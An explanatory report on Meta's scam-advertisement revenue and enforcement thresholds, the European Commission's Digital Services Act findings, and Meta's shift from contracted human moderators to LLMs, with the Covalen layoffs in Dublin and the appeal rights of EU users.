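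User reports are not a reliable measure of how common scam advertisements are. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) warns that victims may not report fraud. For example, people who donate to a fake animal rescue expect nothing in return, so many never learn that it was a scam.

Outsiders can count scams in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, but Meta has made those counts less reliable too. In 2024 its staff identified the search terms Japanese users entered to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent results. They wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because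 Meta also removed the advertisements from its platforms. Those removals benefit users, but if Meta removes scams more thoroughly from the results regulators are likely to check than from elsewhere, those results will make the whole platform look cleaner than it is.

### Meta's internal estimates and thresholds

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods. Scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to provide the corrected figure.

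Meta planned to reduce such advertisements' share of its revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. Because its revenue was growing, the money from them would fall more slowly than the share. At 7.3%, they would still account for almost $15 billion of Meta's 2025 revenue of just over $200 billion.

Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. A hypothetical example shows the effect of this threshold. Suppose Meta's software flags 10,000 suspicious advertisers, of whom 6,670 are fraudsters. It assigns a 97% probability of fraud to 1,000 advertisers, 80% to 4,000 and 50% to 5,000, and these probabilities are accurate. A better model might find enough evidence to split the 80% group into 3,000 advertisers at 98% and 1,000 at 26%.

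| | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Share of fraudsters banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, 95% threshold | 970 | 30 | 15% |
| Existing model, 75% threshold | 4,170 | 830 | 63% |
| Better model, 95% threshold | 3,910 | 90 | 59% |

Meta could ban about four times as many fraudsters by lowering the threshold, but it would also ban 800 more honest businesses. The better model allows Meta to ban almost as many fraudsters with far fewer mistakes. This is the best argument for Meta's investment in AI, provided the company acts on the results.

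The documents suggest that Meta often left advertisers' accounts open after repeated violations. It let a small advertiser collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before blocking it, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. For suspected scammers below the 95% threshold, the higher auction price was meant to make fraud less profitable. Meta would sell fewer scam advertisements but earn more from each one. Stone said that in tests, scam reports had fallen and total advertising revenue had fallen slightly.

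In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also had a limit on how much revenue its actions could cost Meta. The limit was 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the highest legal risk. If the limit was binding, the team could have blocked advertisements worth only about 4% of that revenue, however accurate its software was. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

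### The Commission's preliminary findings

The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024. It used Meta's replies and internal responses, outside evidence, and complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators had received. It concluded that millions of deceptive advertisements had produced billions of views in the EU.

One charge is that Meta did not properly assess how likely and how severe the risk was. The DSA requires the largest platforms to analyse such risks every year. The European Commission found that Meta had not sufficiently examined tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment.

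The other charge is that Meta did too little to reduce the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments. According to the Commission, Meta failed to adopt or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that scammers create to post large numbers of advertisements, often automatically, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting scams. The Commission had already made a broader preliminary finding, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), that Meta lacked simple ways to report illegal content.

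The Commission gave six examples of what Meta could do:

- find out who is behind each advertisement, for instance by verifying advertisers
- let users easily report large numbers of suspected scams
- use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments
- exchange warnings about suspicious content with trusted outsiders such as banks
- give human reviewers enough training and resources to recognise scams and act on them
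- adopt effective measures to detect scam advertisements and act on them, both before and after users report them.

The findings are preliminary. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be at least $12 billion. The Commission has not set a date for a decision or proposed an amount. It did not assess Meta's new LLMs in its announcement.

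Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. It also said it works with law enforcement, verifies advertisers and uses AI to detect impersonation of celebrities. These measures are relevant to the charges, but the removal totals do not rebut them, because the Commission objects to the advertisements that still reach users.

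BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, had sent the Commission evidence from 13 of its members. BEUC's director said in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that Meta had "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal". In context, this probably means that Meta rejected those reports and left the advertisements up. BEUC also wants the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google, since its members found financial scams on all three companies' platforms.

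### Whether better detection would be enough

Better detection would help with the charge about fake accounts and the request for effective measures against scams. It would not by itself give users a better reporting tool, produce a sound risk assessment or set up exchanges with banks. Even for fake accounts, a model that analyzes text and images may not be suitable. Meta's threat report describes 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. They had posted little or nothing for a model to analyze, and Meta found them partly because their Hindi names were combinations no native speaker would choose. According to the report, coordination, structural oddities and tips from partners often expose an operation when its content does not.

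In several cases that Reuters reported, Meta's software had already detected the problem. In November 2025 the reporter Jeff Horwitz bought advertisements promising a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's systems shut down his advertisements in an early test through an ordinary account. He then rented accounts belonging to large Chinese agencies, and the advertisements ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool also offered to write more persuasive versions.

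The difference was a rule that protected the agencies from mistaken removals. When software flagged their advertisements, they stayed up until a person checked them, which could take days or never happen. An LLM could do that second check in seconds, so AI might help a great deal here. But Meta could also have paused the advertisements until someone reviewed them.

Meta sometimes did not act on violations it had confirmed because of the revenue at stake. In May 2025 its staff found 800 accounts in China that had run $28 million of prohibited advertisements in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, one employee said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for about $2.8 million of the monthly total. Stone said that the numbers were not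 final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

In the second half of 2024, a special team using Meta's existing technology cut the share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The quality of the software does not easily explain why the share halved and then rose most of the way back within about a year.

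As with hateful posts, even a perfect model would remove only the scams that Meta's rules ban. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, such as fake concert tickets and 80% discounts on designer clothes, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

Verification addresses a different weakness, the ability of banned scammers to return under new names. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads since February 2026 for websites that use AI to undress people in photos. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but many came from repeat offenders. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* traced many ads containing child abuse imagery to apparently fake people or businesses, whose Facebook accounts were often empty and shared the same profile picture.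 An identity check should stop many such accounts before they submit any ads.

Mandatory verification would not stop all scam advertisements, because scammers rent verified accounts and use AI to forge documents. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, it immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls over a year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But it had also built its own AI to scan Meta's advertisements, opened a public reporting portal and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Those results support Stone's argument that verification "works best in concert with other, higher-impact tools". They also suggest that Meta acts faster when inaction is expensive, since its staff had calculated that the fines could exceed its entire profit in Taiwan.

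Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion at its 2024 level. It expected penalties for scam advertisements of no more than $1 billion, and according to the documents, it decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said that verified advertisers now provided 70% of its revenue, up from 55% in 2024. The maximum fine under the DSA would exceed the estimated first-year cost of verification, although the Commission may impose much less.

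If Meta verified advertisers only in the EU, some of the scams would probably move to other countries. When Taiwan's rules blocked an advertisement there, Meta's software showed it more often to users in the other countries the advertiser had selected. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and its staff noted that the harm had moved to those countries.

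## The replacement of contracted reviewers

The European Commission's suggestions for dealing with scams included giving human reviewers enough training and resources. Meta has been reducing its use of them in 2026. Vendors employed most of Meta's reviewers, and one, Covalen in Dublin, put more than 1,100 jobs at risk between November 2025 and April 2026. Many of those jobs were in AI annotation, which includes labelling the material that models learn from, so the cuts affected people who helped train the AI as well as people whose work it was taking over.

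### From "the next few years" to half of all requests

Meta did not say in March how many contract jobs would be lost, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, quoted two examples of work that Meta considered better suited to AI: repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics.

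By late June, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to the *Financial Times* report that heise summarised.

Several other summaries of that report contain errors. eMarketer's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* stated that Meta would replace more than 90% of its "content review employees", the same mistake as Social Media Today's headline. Social Media Today also failed to mention the limit to certain types of content and concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and advertisements. The Decoder wrote that the first half was replaced in 2025, but Meta wrote in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy the new systems.

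The share of requests an LLM takes over can be very different from the share of jobs it replaces. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 requests, of which 500 are simple and take 30 seconds each, and the rest take two minutes each. If an LLM takes over all the simple ones, the reviewers handle half as many requests, but their working time falls by only 20%. Meta says it wants people to keep the most complex decisions, so reviewers' hours have probably fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of requests they handle.

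The 90% target also applies to only part of the work. If the content types it covers made up 60% of requests, and LLMs handled half of the rest, 74% of all requests would go to LLMs instead of people.

Meta has not published a newer share and, as of early December, does not appear to have said whether it would reach nine in ten by the end of the year. It said in the November statement that Harrison Dupré quoted that it "began experimenting with more advanced AI systems" earlier in the year. This is a modest description of technology that had replaced half of all review requests by June. The same article relays employees' complaints that Meta's internal moderation teams were also badly understaffed.

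### Vendor contracts and the cost of AI

The change was expected to save Meta billions of dollars a year. People who spoke to the *Financial Times* believed Meta's main motive was to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality, citing the tests in which its LLMs made fewer mistakes than people.

Reviewers' pay alone can hardly account for savings in the billions. Vendors employed roughly 15,000 reviewers for Meta in early 2022. A union organiser said AI workers at Irish outsourcing firms earned an average of €32,000 a year, and if all the reviewers earned that much, their annual pay would total €480 million. Vendors charge more than they pay in wages, but many reviewers work in countries where pay is much lower than in Ireland. Unless the estimate is too high, it presumably includes other costs, such as annotation, office space or jobs at Meta itself.

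The savings are also small beside Meta's spending on AI. Meta planned to invest at least $130 billion in AI chips and infrastructure in 2026, so a saving of $2 billion would cover about 1.5% of that. Cost could still be an important motive, because a company under pressure to justify very large investments may look for savings everywhere. In an April memo that did not concern the vendors, Meta told its own employees that job cuts would "allow us to offset the other investments we're making", The Journal, an Irish news site, reported.

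Meta may well want both better quality and lower costs, but a company interested only in quality could keep its reviewers alongside the AI and give them more time for difficult cases. In March, Meta said it would concentrate on "strengthening our internal systems and workforce", but two months later it cut that workforce by a tenth.

When Meta ends or reduces a contract, the vendor has to consult the workers, dismiss them and pay any severance. Christy Hoffman, who heads the international trade union federation UNI Global, said of the Covalen dispute that under outsourcing "responsibility is pushed down the supply chain".

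### Covalen's first round of cuts

Covalen is a subsidiary of the recruitment company CPL and had about 2,000 employees in Dublin. In November 2025 it announced 420 job losses, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). Many of those affected did annotation work, which involved assessing online content. A month earlier, Meta had said it would cut some of its own moderation jobs in the United States because of advances in technology.

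By early January, Covalen had moved 108 people to other work, mainly long-serving employees or speakers of European languages in high demand. About 300 others lost their jobs, which is probably why some reports give 300 as the size of the first round.

Covalen offered only the severance that Irish law requires. The Communications Workers' Union's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026) gives this as one week's pay plus two weeks' pay for each year of service, with weekly pay capped at €600. Anyone with less than two years' service gets nothing. Some workers were also angry that Covalen had offered no help to Asian colleagues who might have trouble with work permits or visas after losing their jobs.

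Union members went on strike on 6 January 2026 for better terms for the workers who were leaving, and for collective bargaining so that the union could negotiate for everyone the next time. TechCentral.ie's *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen to strike over union recognition* (2026) reports that the union announced two more days of strikes, for 15 and 16 January. The workers also asked for a pay review, paid sick leave, remote working and formal recognition of specialist roles. Ian McArdle, the union's deputy general secretary, accused Covalen of trying to dismiss some people shortly before they reached two years' service.

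Covalen said that it respected the right to strike but that its "commitment to direct and meaningful dialogue remains unchanged". It used the same words in May. In practice, it preferred to deal with employees directly, while the union wanted to represent them.

### The second round, April and May 2026

On 27 April, Covalen told its staff at a meeting that 720 more jobs were at risk. Over 500 were in AI annotation, and the others were in content moderation, quality analysis and management. Managers attributed the cuts to a change in "business conditions" and said they were unrelated to performance. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a factsheet from the EU agency for living and working conditions, linked the cuts to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers for content moderation.

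That explanation fits the moderation jobs better than the annotation jobs. Annotators at Covalen taught AI tools how to respond to disturbing prompts and requests about illegal activity, although some also removed harmful posts. An LLM that reviews posts does not automatically replace the people who prepare its training data. Neither company has explained why Meta needed so much less annotation from Covalen.

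Severance was a bigger problem this time because so many of the workers were new. About 400 of them would get nothing, including 58 who would fall a few weeks short of the two years of service required, according to The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike*. The table shows the legal minimum severance for someone who earns €32,000 a year, or about €615 a week.

| Length of service | Weeks of pay | Severance |
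|---|---|---|
| One year and 11 months | 0 | €0 |
| Two years | 5 | €3,000 |
| Three years | 7 | €4,200 |
| Five years | 11 | €6,600 |

Larger payments are normal in Ireland's technology industry, and the outsourcing companies Accenture and Genpact had offered them to laid-off workers. Covalen's employees argued that Covalen could afford to do the same. CPL made a profit of €26.1 million in 2024, although it warned in late 2025 that it would have to restructure. Paying all 400 excluded workers the €3,000 due after two years would have cost €1.2 million, less than 5% of that profit.

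The union also objected to Meta's "cooling-off" period, which required people moving between its vendors to wait six months before doing similar work for Meta. It argued that the rule kept workers out of jobs in their own industry. The wait could be especially serious for a dismissed annotator whose permission to stay in Ireland depended on having a job.

Meta did not address the waiting period in its reply to The Journal. A spokesperson said Meta was "approaching this transformation thoughtfully", would reduce its reliance on vendors and would report on how its AI systems performed. Covalen said it was consulting the affected teams and following the legal process. It also said all employees could use its wellbeing programme.

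The workers disputed that the legal process had begun properly. Irish law requires 30 days of consultation, and they said Covalen counted from the video call on 27 April, a week before managers first met the employees' representatives. They also asked how much compensation Covalen receives when Meta reduces or ends a contract, since that money could go towards severance.

More than 100 union members voted to strike on 15 and 22 May. By then Covalen had proposed 704 redundancies, according to RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts*. Owen O'Reilly, a Covalen content analyst and union representative, said over 500 of these were definite. Covalen does not appear to have published a final number.

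The second strike came just after Meta announced redundancies among its own staff in Ireland. RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses* reported that about 350 of Meta's 1,800 employees there received notices that they might lose their jobs. That was half the number at Covalen. The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, told the Meta employees that "the Government will have your back". The union said its own requests for government help at Covalen had gone unanswered, according to the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action*.

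### Cuts at other vendors

Meta's largest known cut to outsourced moderation came before the new AI. In 2025 it ended a contract with the Canadian company Telus, whose subsidiary in Barcelona had moderated Facebook and Instagram since 2018. This affected 2,059 employees, according to union figures in The European Conservative's *Meta Content Moderator Jobs Slashed as 2,000 Laid Off in Spain*. People Matters' *Meta ends contract, prompting layoffs of 2,000 employees* reported that two Spanish unions had confirmed the layoffs. The European Conservative connected the layoffs with Meta's retreat from proactive moderation that January. This is plausible, because software that searches for fewer violations also sends fewer doubtful posts to human reviewers.

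In Nairobi, the outsourcing company Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in 2026 after Meta ended a major contract. WHIO, an American broadcaster, reported that Sama had already stopped moderating content for Meta and was labelling data for Meta's AI. These workers were therefore not moderators whom an LLM had replaced. In February, Sama workers had complained about having to watch explicit and apparently private footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended the contract less than two months later, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

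| Vendor | Jobs | Main work | Connection with the new AI enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telus, Barcelona, 2025 | 2,059 | Content moderation | Predates the announcement |
| Covalen, Dublin, from November 2025 | About 300 | Largely annotation | Unclear |
| Sama, Nairobi, 2026 | 1,108 | Data labelling | No direct connection known |
| Covalen, Dublin, April 2026 | 704 proposed | Over 500 in AI annotation | Follows Meta's plan to use fewer vendors |

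These add up to about 4,200 jobs, but they can't all be counted as reviewers replaced by LLMs. Only a few hundred, at Covalen, were moderation or related jobs that a vendor cut after Meta's announcement. Vendors have probably made other such cuts, since heise reported that the first job losses would be at vendors whose contracts Meta did not renew.

Nobody outside Meta can calculate the total without current headcounts. The figure of 15,000 vendor reviewers is almost five years old, and Engadget reported only that Meta used "thousands of contractors" in March 2026. The DSA requires Meta to report its moderation staff for each official EU language, and in 2025 Meta listed one reviewer for Maltese. Successive EU reports can show which European languages are losing reviewers, but they provide little information about staffing in Kenya or the Philippines.

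### Meta's own layoffs and Project OT

On 20 May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. It also moved 7,000 employees to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The 8,000 does not include people who work for Covalen, Telus or Sama, because they are not Meta employees.

The May layoffs were the first stage of a plan called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Zuckerberg and his senior team developed it in January, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Under the plan, AI agents would do the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of staff would supervise the agents. One human resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as Meta's cut of roughly 25% three years earlier.

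Meta had planned a second round of job cuts for November, but Zuckerberg called it off on the night of 19 May, hours before the first round began. Reuters could not establish why. Meta confirmed that it had considered cutting some teams by 60% but said it never intended to cut the whole company by that much.

Judging by Meta's internal data, the agents seem to have achieved less than Meta had planned for. Code changes to its internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, but changes that gave users new or better features rose by only 36%. Serious technical and security incidents increased by 40%. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that AI agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than Meta had expected.

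These results show that Meta's leaders can overestimate how soon AI will be ready to take over people's work. They do not show that LLMs are bad at reviewing posts, because they concern software development, and deciding whether a post breaks a written rule is a much narrower task than running a team of engineers. Zuckerberg also promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, but this does not protect vendors' employees, whose jobs depend on their contracts.

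### Harm to reviewers

Reviewers can spend hours at a time watching violence and child abuse, and sparing them this is one of the best reasons to automate the work. Aswad and colleagues named this as a possible benefit in their response to Meta's March announcement. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have been in court with Meta and Sama since 2022 over low wages and what they describe as too little mental health support.

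Whether AI reduces the harm depends on which posts it handles. Suppose a reviewer judges 300 posts a day, and 30 of them are graphic. If an LLM handles 27 of the graphic posts, only about 1% of the reviewer's remaining posts are graphic. If the LLM instead clears 200 harmless posts, 30 of the remaining 100 are graphic. If fewer reviewers were then kept on and each still had to judge 300 posts a day, each would see 90 graphic posts a day, up from 30.

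Meta's plan to automate repetitive reviews of graphic content would reduce reviewers' exposure to it. In 2025, however, Meta was already using LLMs to clear harmless posts from reviewers' queues, which raises the share of graphic material in the posts that remain. Meta does not appear to have published figures on how much graphic material its remaining reviewers see.

Automation also moves some of the exposure to disturbing material onto annotators, who have to look at it so that a model can learn to recognise it. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university, cites a 2023 *Time* investigation that found Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content. Their labels helped train an earlier version of ChatGPT.

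*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the technology writer Charles Arthur, who wrote that people disapprove when moderation traumatises workers but complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does it instead. Heer agreed that Meta could not win, but added that Meta had created the problem by building such enormous platforms.

The conflict is less stark than Arthur suggests, because Meta and its vendors can reduce the harm without leaving reviewers worse off. They could automate the most graphic work, move experienced people to other tasks and give the rest proper severance. Covalen's workers asked for better pay and conditions, and for fair terms if they had to leave, not to keep watching disturbing videos. The harm is a strong argument for changing the job, but it does not justify dismissing someone after 23 months with nothing, especially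 since psychological injuries can outlast the job that caused them.

### What the models still need from reviewers

Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions, which go out of date as slang, scams and Meta's rules change. Reviewers also notice new tricks. Workers in the industry told The Journal that people who post child abuse images are often skilled at disguising them to get past automated checks.

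Meta does not need to keep every reviewer to get new labels. Suppose it wants 500 new examples a year for each of 30 types of violation in 40 languages, and has three people judge each example. That is 1.8 million judgements. If one person can make 300 careful judgements a week for 45 weeks a year, about 130 people could do the work. Even if Meta needed four times as many examples, it would need about 530 people, compared with the 15,000 its vendors once employed.

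Labellers need to speak the language they work on, so a Polish speaker cannot fill in for an Amharic speaker. Covalen mostly found new work for staff who had long service or spoke European languages in demand. That preserved some experience, but a company that keeps people on this basis may lose speakers of the languages its models handle worst.

Experienced reviewers are also slow to replace, since new ones need about two months of training. The six-month waiting period makes this worse for Meta by keeping trained reviewers from other vendors that might need them for the same work.

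RMIT's newsletter reports that AI companies increasingly prefer specialist annotators to people who do basic classification, and cites *The Economist*'s observation that advertisements for annotators with PhDs have become fairly common. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta has assigned highly skilled engineers to label data. Their work included writing software puzzles to train AI, so they did not replace Covalen's annotators. But Meta evidently still needs a great deal of human work to train its models, even as it ends contracts with companies that supplied such work.

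As LLMs take over more requests, the decisions that people still make also become less suitable for training. If reviewers receive only the cases where a model has low confidence, Meta gets no human decisions on the posts that the model misjudges with high confidence. A model trained on the reviewers' decisions would keep making those mistakes. Meta can avoid this by also sending reviewers a random sample of posts that the model judged with high confidence, including some it left up. The sample would have to be large enough to find rare mistakes in every language, and Meta would have to keep paying people to check posts that the model nearly always judged correctly.

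## Appeals and the decisions left to people

In 2020 Facebook's reviewers decided users' appeals and expected to spend more of their time on them. As Meta cuts the number of reviewers, it has promised that people will still make the final decision when a user appeals an account closure, but it has made no such promise about removed posts.

### What Meta reserves for people

In March 2026, Meta listed the work that people would keep:

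- writing the rules
- designing, training and evaluating the AI systems, and measuring their performance
- making the final decision on appeals against account disablement, the closing of an account for breaking the rules
- informing law enforcement when the law requires it
- making other complex, high-impact decisions, which Meta did not specify.

The list covers appeals over closed accounts but not the original decision to close one. Software can therefore ban someone by itself, and a user who does not appeal may never get a human decision.

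The promise about law enforcement is also narrower than it sounds. Meta says that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last three months of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. The center is an American nonprofit that passes such reports on to the police, so Meta may not count sending them there as informing law enforcement. Meta did not say in March whether a person checks each report.

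### From notice to outcome

Suppose Meta removes the Danish bakery's photo of the note on its door. A classifier, an LLM or a reviewer may have made the decision. The owner receives a notice and can request a review, directly or through the support assistant. Meta wrote in March that users could still appeal but didn't say who would decide, so an LLM may now handle some or all appeals over posts. If the owner loses, they can ask the Oversight Board to take the case, but the Board hears very few.

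Meta closes accounts in two ways, as the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains. After most violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike, which expires after a year. More strikes bring more restrictions, and Meta automatically closes an account that reaches a set number. In the other way, which the Board calls "one and done," Meta closes an account after a single violation that it considers serious enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or threatening to kill someone.

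A person should then make the final decision on any appeal. It is hard to tell from users' experiences how this works in practice. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not request another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation.

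Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who could reach only chatbots after her ban in September, learned within minutes of appealing that Meta had closed her case and that she could not appeal again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to CBC reporting relayed by SmarterArticles.

A refusal within minutes suggests that no one reviewed the appeal carefully. A reviewer may have spent a few seconds confirming a model's recommendation. Or software may reject many appeals at an early stage, and Meta may count only a later stage as the final decision. The Next Web reported that Meta announced in March that AI would handle appeals. For closed accounts, this contradicts Meta's own page. Meta could clear this up by publishing the share of appeals that a person reads.

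### How a low appeal rate hides mistakes

Appeals matter more when software makes most decisions, because one fault in a model can affect thousands of users before anyone at Meta notices. A sudden rise in successful appeals is an early warning of such a fault. Meta also trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals, so the models cannot learn in this way from mistakes that nobody challenges.

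But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes a company makes. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. The table shows three possible outcomes of the appeals.

| Appeals process | Wrongly removed posts appealed | Posts restored | Restored, as a share of all removals | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to use, careful reviewers | 500 | 450 | 4.5% | 550 |
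| Hard to use, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 0.9% | 910 |
| Easy to use, the same model decides again | 500 | 50 | 0.5% | 950 |

In every case, 10% of the software's removals are wrong, but it looks most accurate under the process that corrects the fewest mistakes. In the last case, the model also confirms 450 of its own mistakes. If the company trained the model on those results, the model would learn to repeat those mistakes.

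Meta's real figures are open to the same doubt. Its reversal rates in the EU in the first half of 2025 were low, at 4.1% for its software's actions and under 1% for closed Facebook accounts. Mistakes may have been rare, but real users may also have given up, or Meta may have wrongly rejected their complaints. Checking a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners did not appeal, would help distinguish between these explanations.

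### Appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

Users in the EU have rights that do not depend on Meta's promises. The main ones are in these articles of the DSA:

- **Article 17** requires a platform to give reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends or closes an account. It must state the facts and the rule, explain how to challenge the decision, and disclose any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision.
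- **Article 20** gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".
- **Article 21** lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision does not bind the platform, and users can still go to court.
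- **Articles 15, 24 and 42** deal with reporting. Platforms must publish the number of complaints and reversals, error rates for automated moderation and the outcomes of disputes before outside bodies. The largest must report twice a year. Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database.

Article 20 goes further than Meta's list of human tasks because it covers removed posts as well as closed accounts. If the bakery's Danish owner lived in Germany, another EU country, Meta could not lawfully leave the owner's complaint entirely to an LLM. But the law does not specify how much a person has to do. A reviewer who reads the caption and looks at the photo clearly meets the requirement. It is less clear whether supervising a model and reading only a few of its decisions is enough.

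Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta marked none of its decisions in the public database as fully automated, so outsiders cannot easily use it to check compliance either.

The outside bodies offer a second opinion that Meta does not control. Germany has two, User Rights in Berlin and Platform Control, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). The platform usually pays for the procedure, and the user pays at most a small fee. Meta can ignore the result, so a user may win and still not get the account back.

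InternetUA also reports that the German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the DSA in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings. The most common complaints were about accounts and services being restricted without proper reasons. These figures are not specific to Meta, so they show that unexplained bans are a wider problem but not how much Meta contributes to it.

### What the Commission made Meta change

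In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge its moderation decisions effectively. Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain an appeal or attach evidence (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Someone trying to prove ownership of a Facebook page, for instance, could not submit a document. Meta disputed the findings and said it had already made changes (Tar, 2025, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*).

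Meta later offered commitments, which the European Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to carry them out. Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Reaching the form for reporting illegal content will take two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

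The text box could make a real difference, even if a model reads it first, because the bakery's owner could now write that a stranger had left the note on the door, which the caption didn't mention. But written explanations also give dishonest users a new way to lie or try to manipulate the model, and AI makes documents easier to forge, so someone still has to judge the evidence.

The commitments spared Meta a possible fine on this part of the case. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that this was the first time the Commission had accepted commitments from Meta under the DSA. The Commission told her that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It could open new proceedings but has none under way on Meta's moderation or complaint handling. Other parts of the case continue, including the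 one on scam advertising.

Martha Dimitratou, founder of Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Both demands address the agreement's weak point, which is that a user can attach three files and still wait months, or be refused without anyone at Meta considering the case.

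### The Oversight Board's first ban case

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board over a post but not over a closed account. In January 2026 the Board took its first case about a permanent ban, which Meta had referred to it. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) called the case difficult because the company's values of safety, voice and dignity were in tension.

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third called her a whore. Meta did not review the two threats until the journalist had complained to people she knew at the company. After her first complaint, Meta removed only the third post. After her second complaint, its staff found the threats and closed the account.

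On 4 June 2026 the Board ruled that Meta had been right to close the account and remove all the posts it had referred. But the Board was "seriously concerned" about how long the threats had stayed up, and noted that someone without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse.

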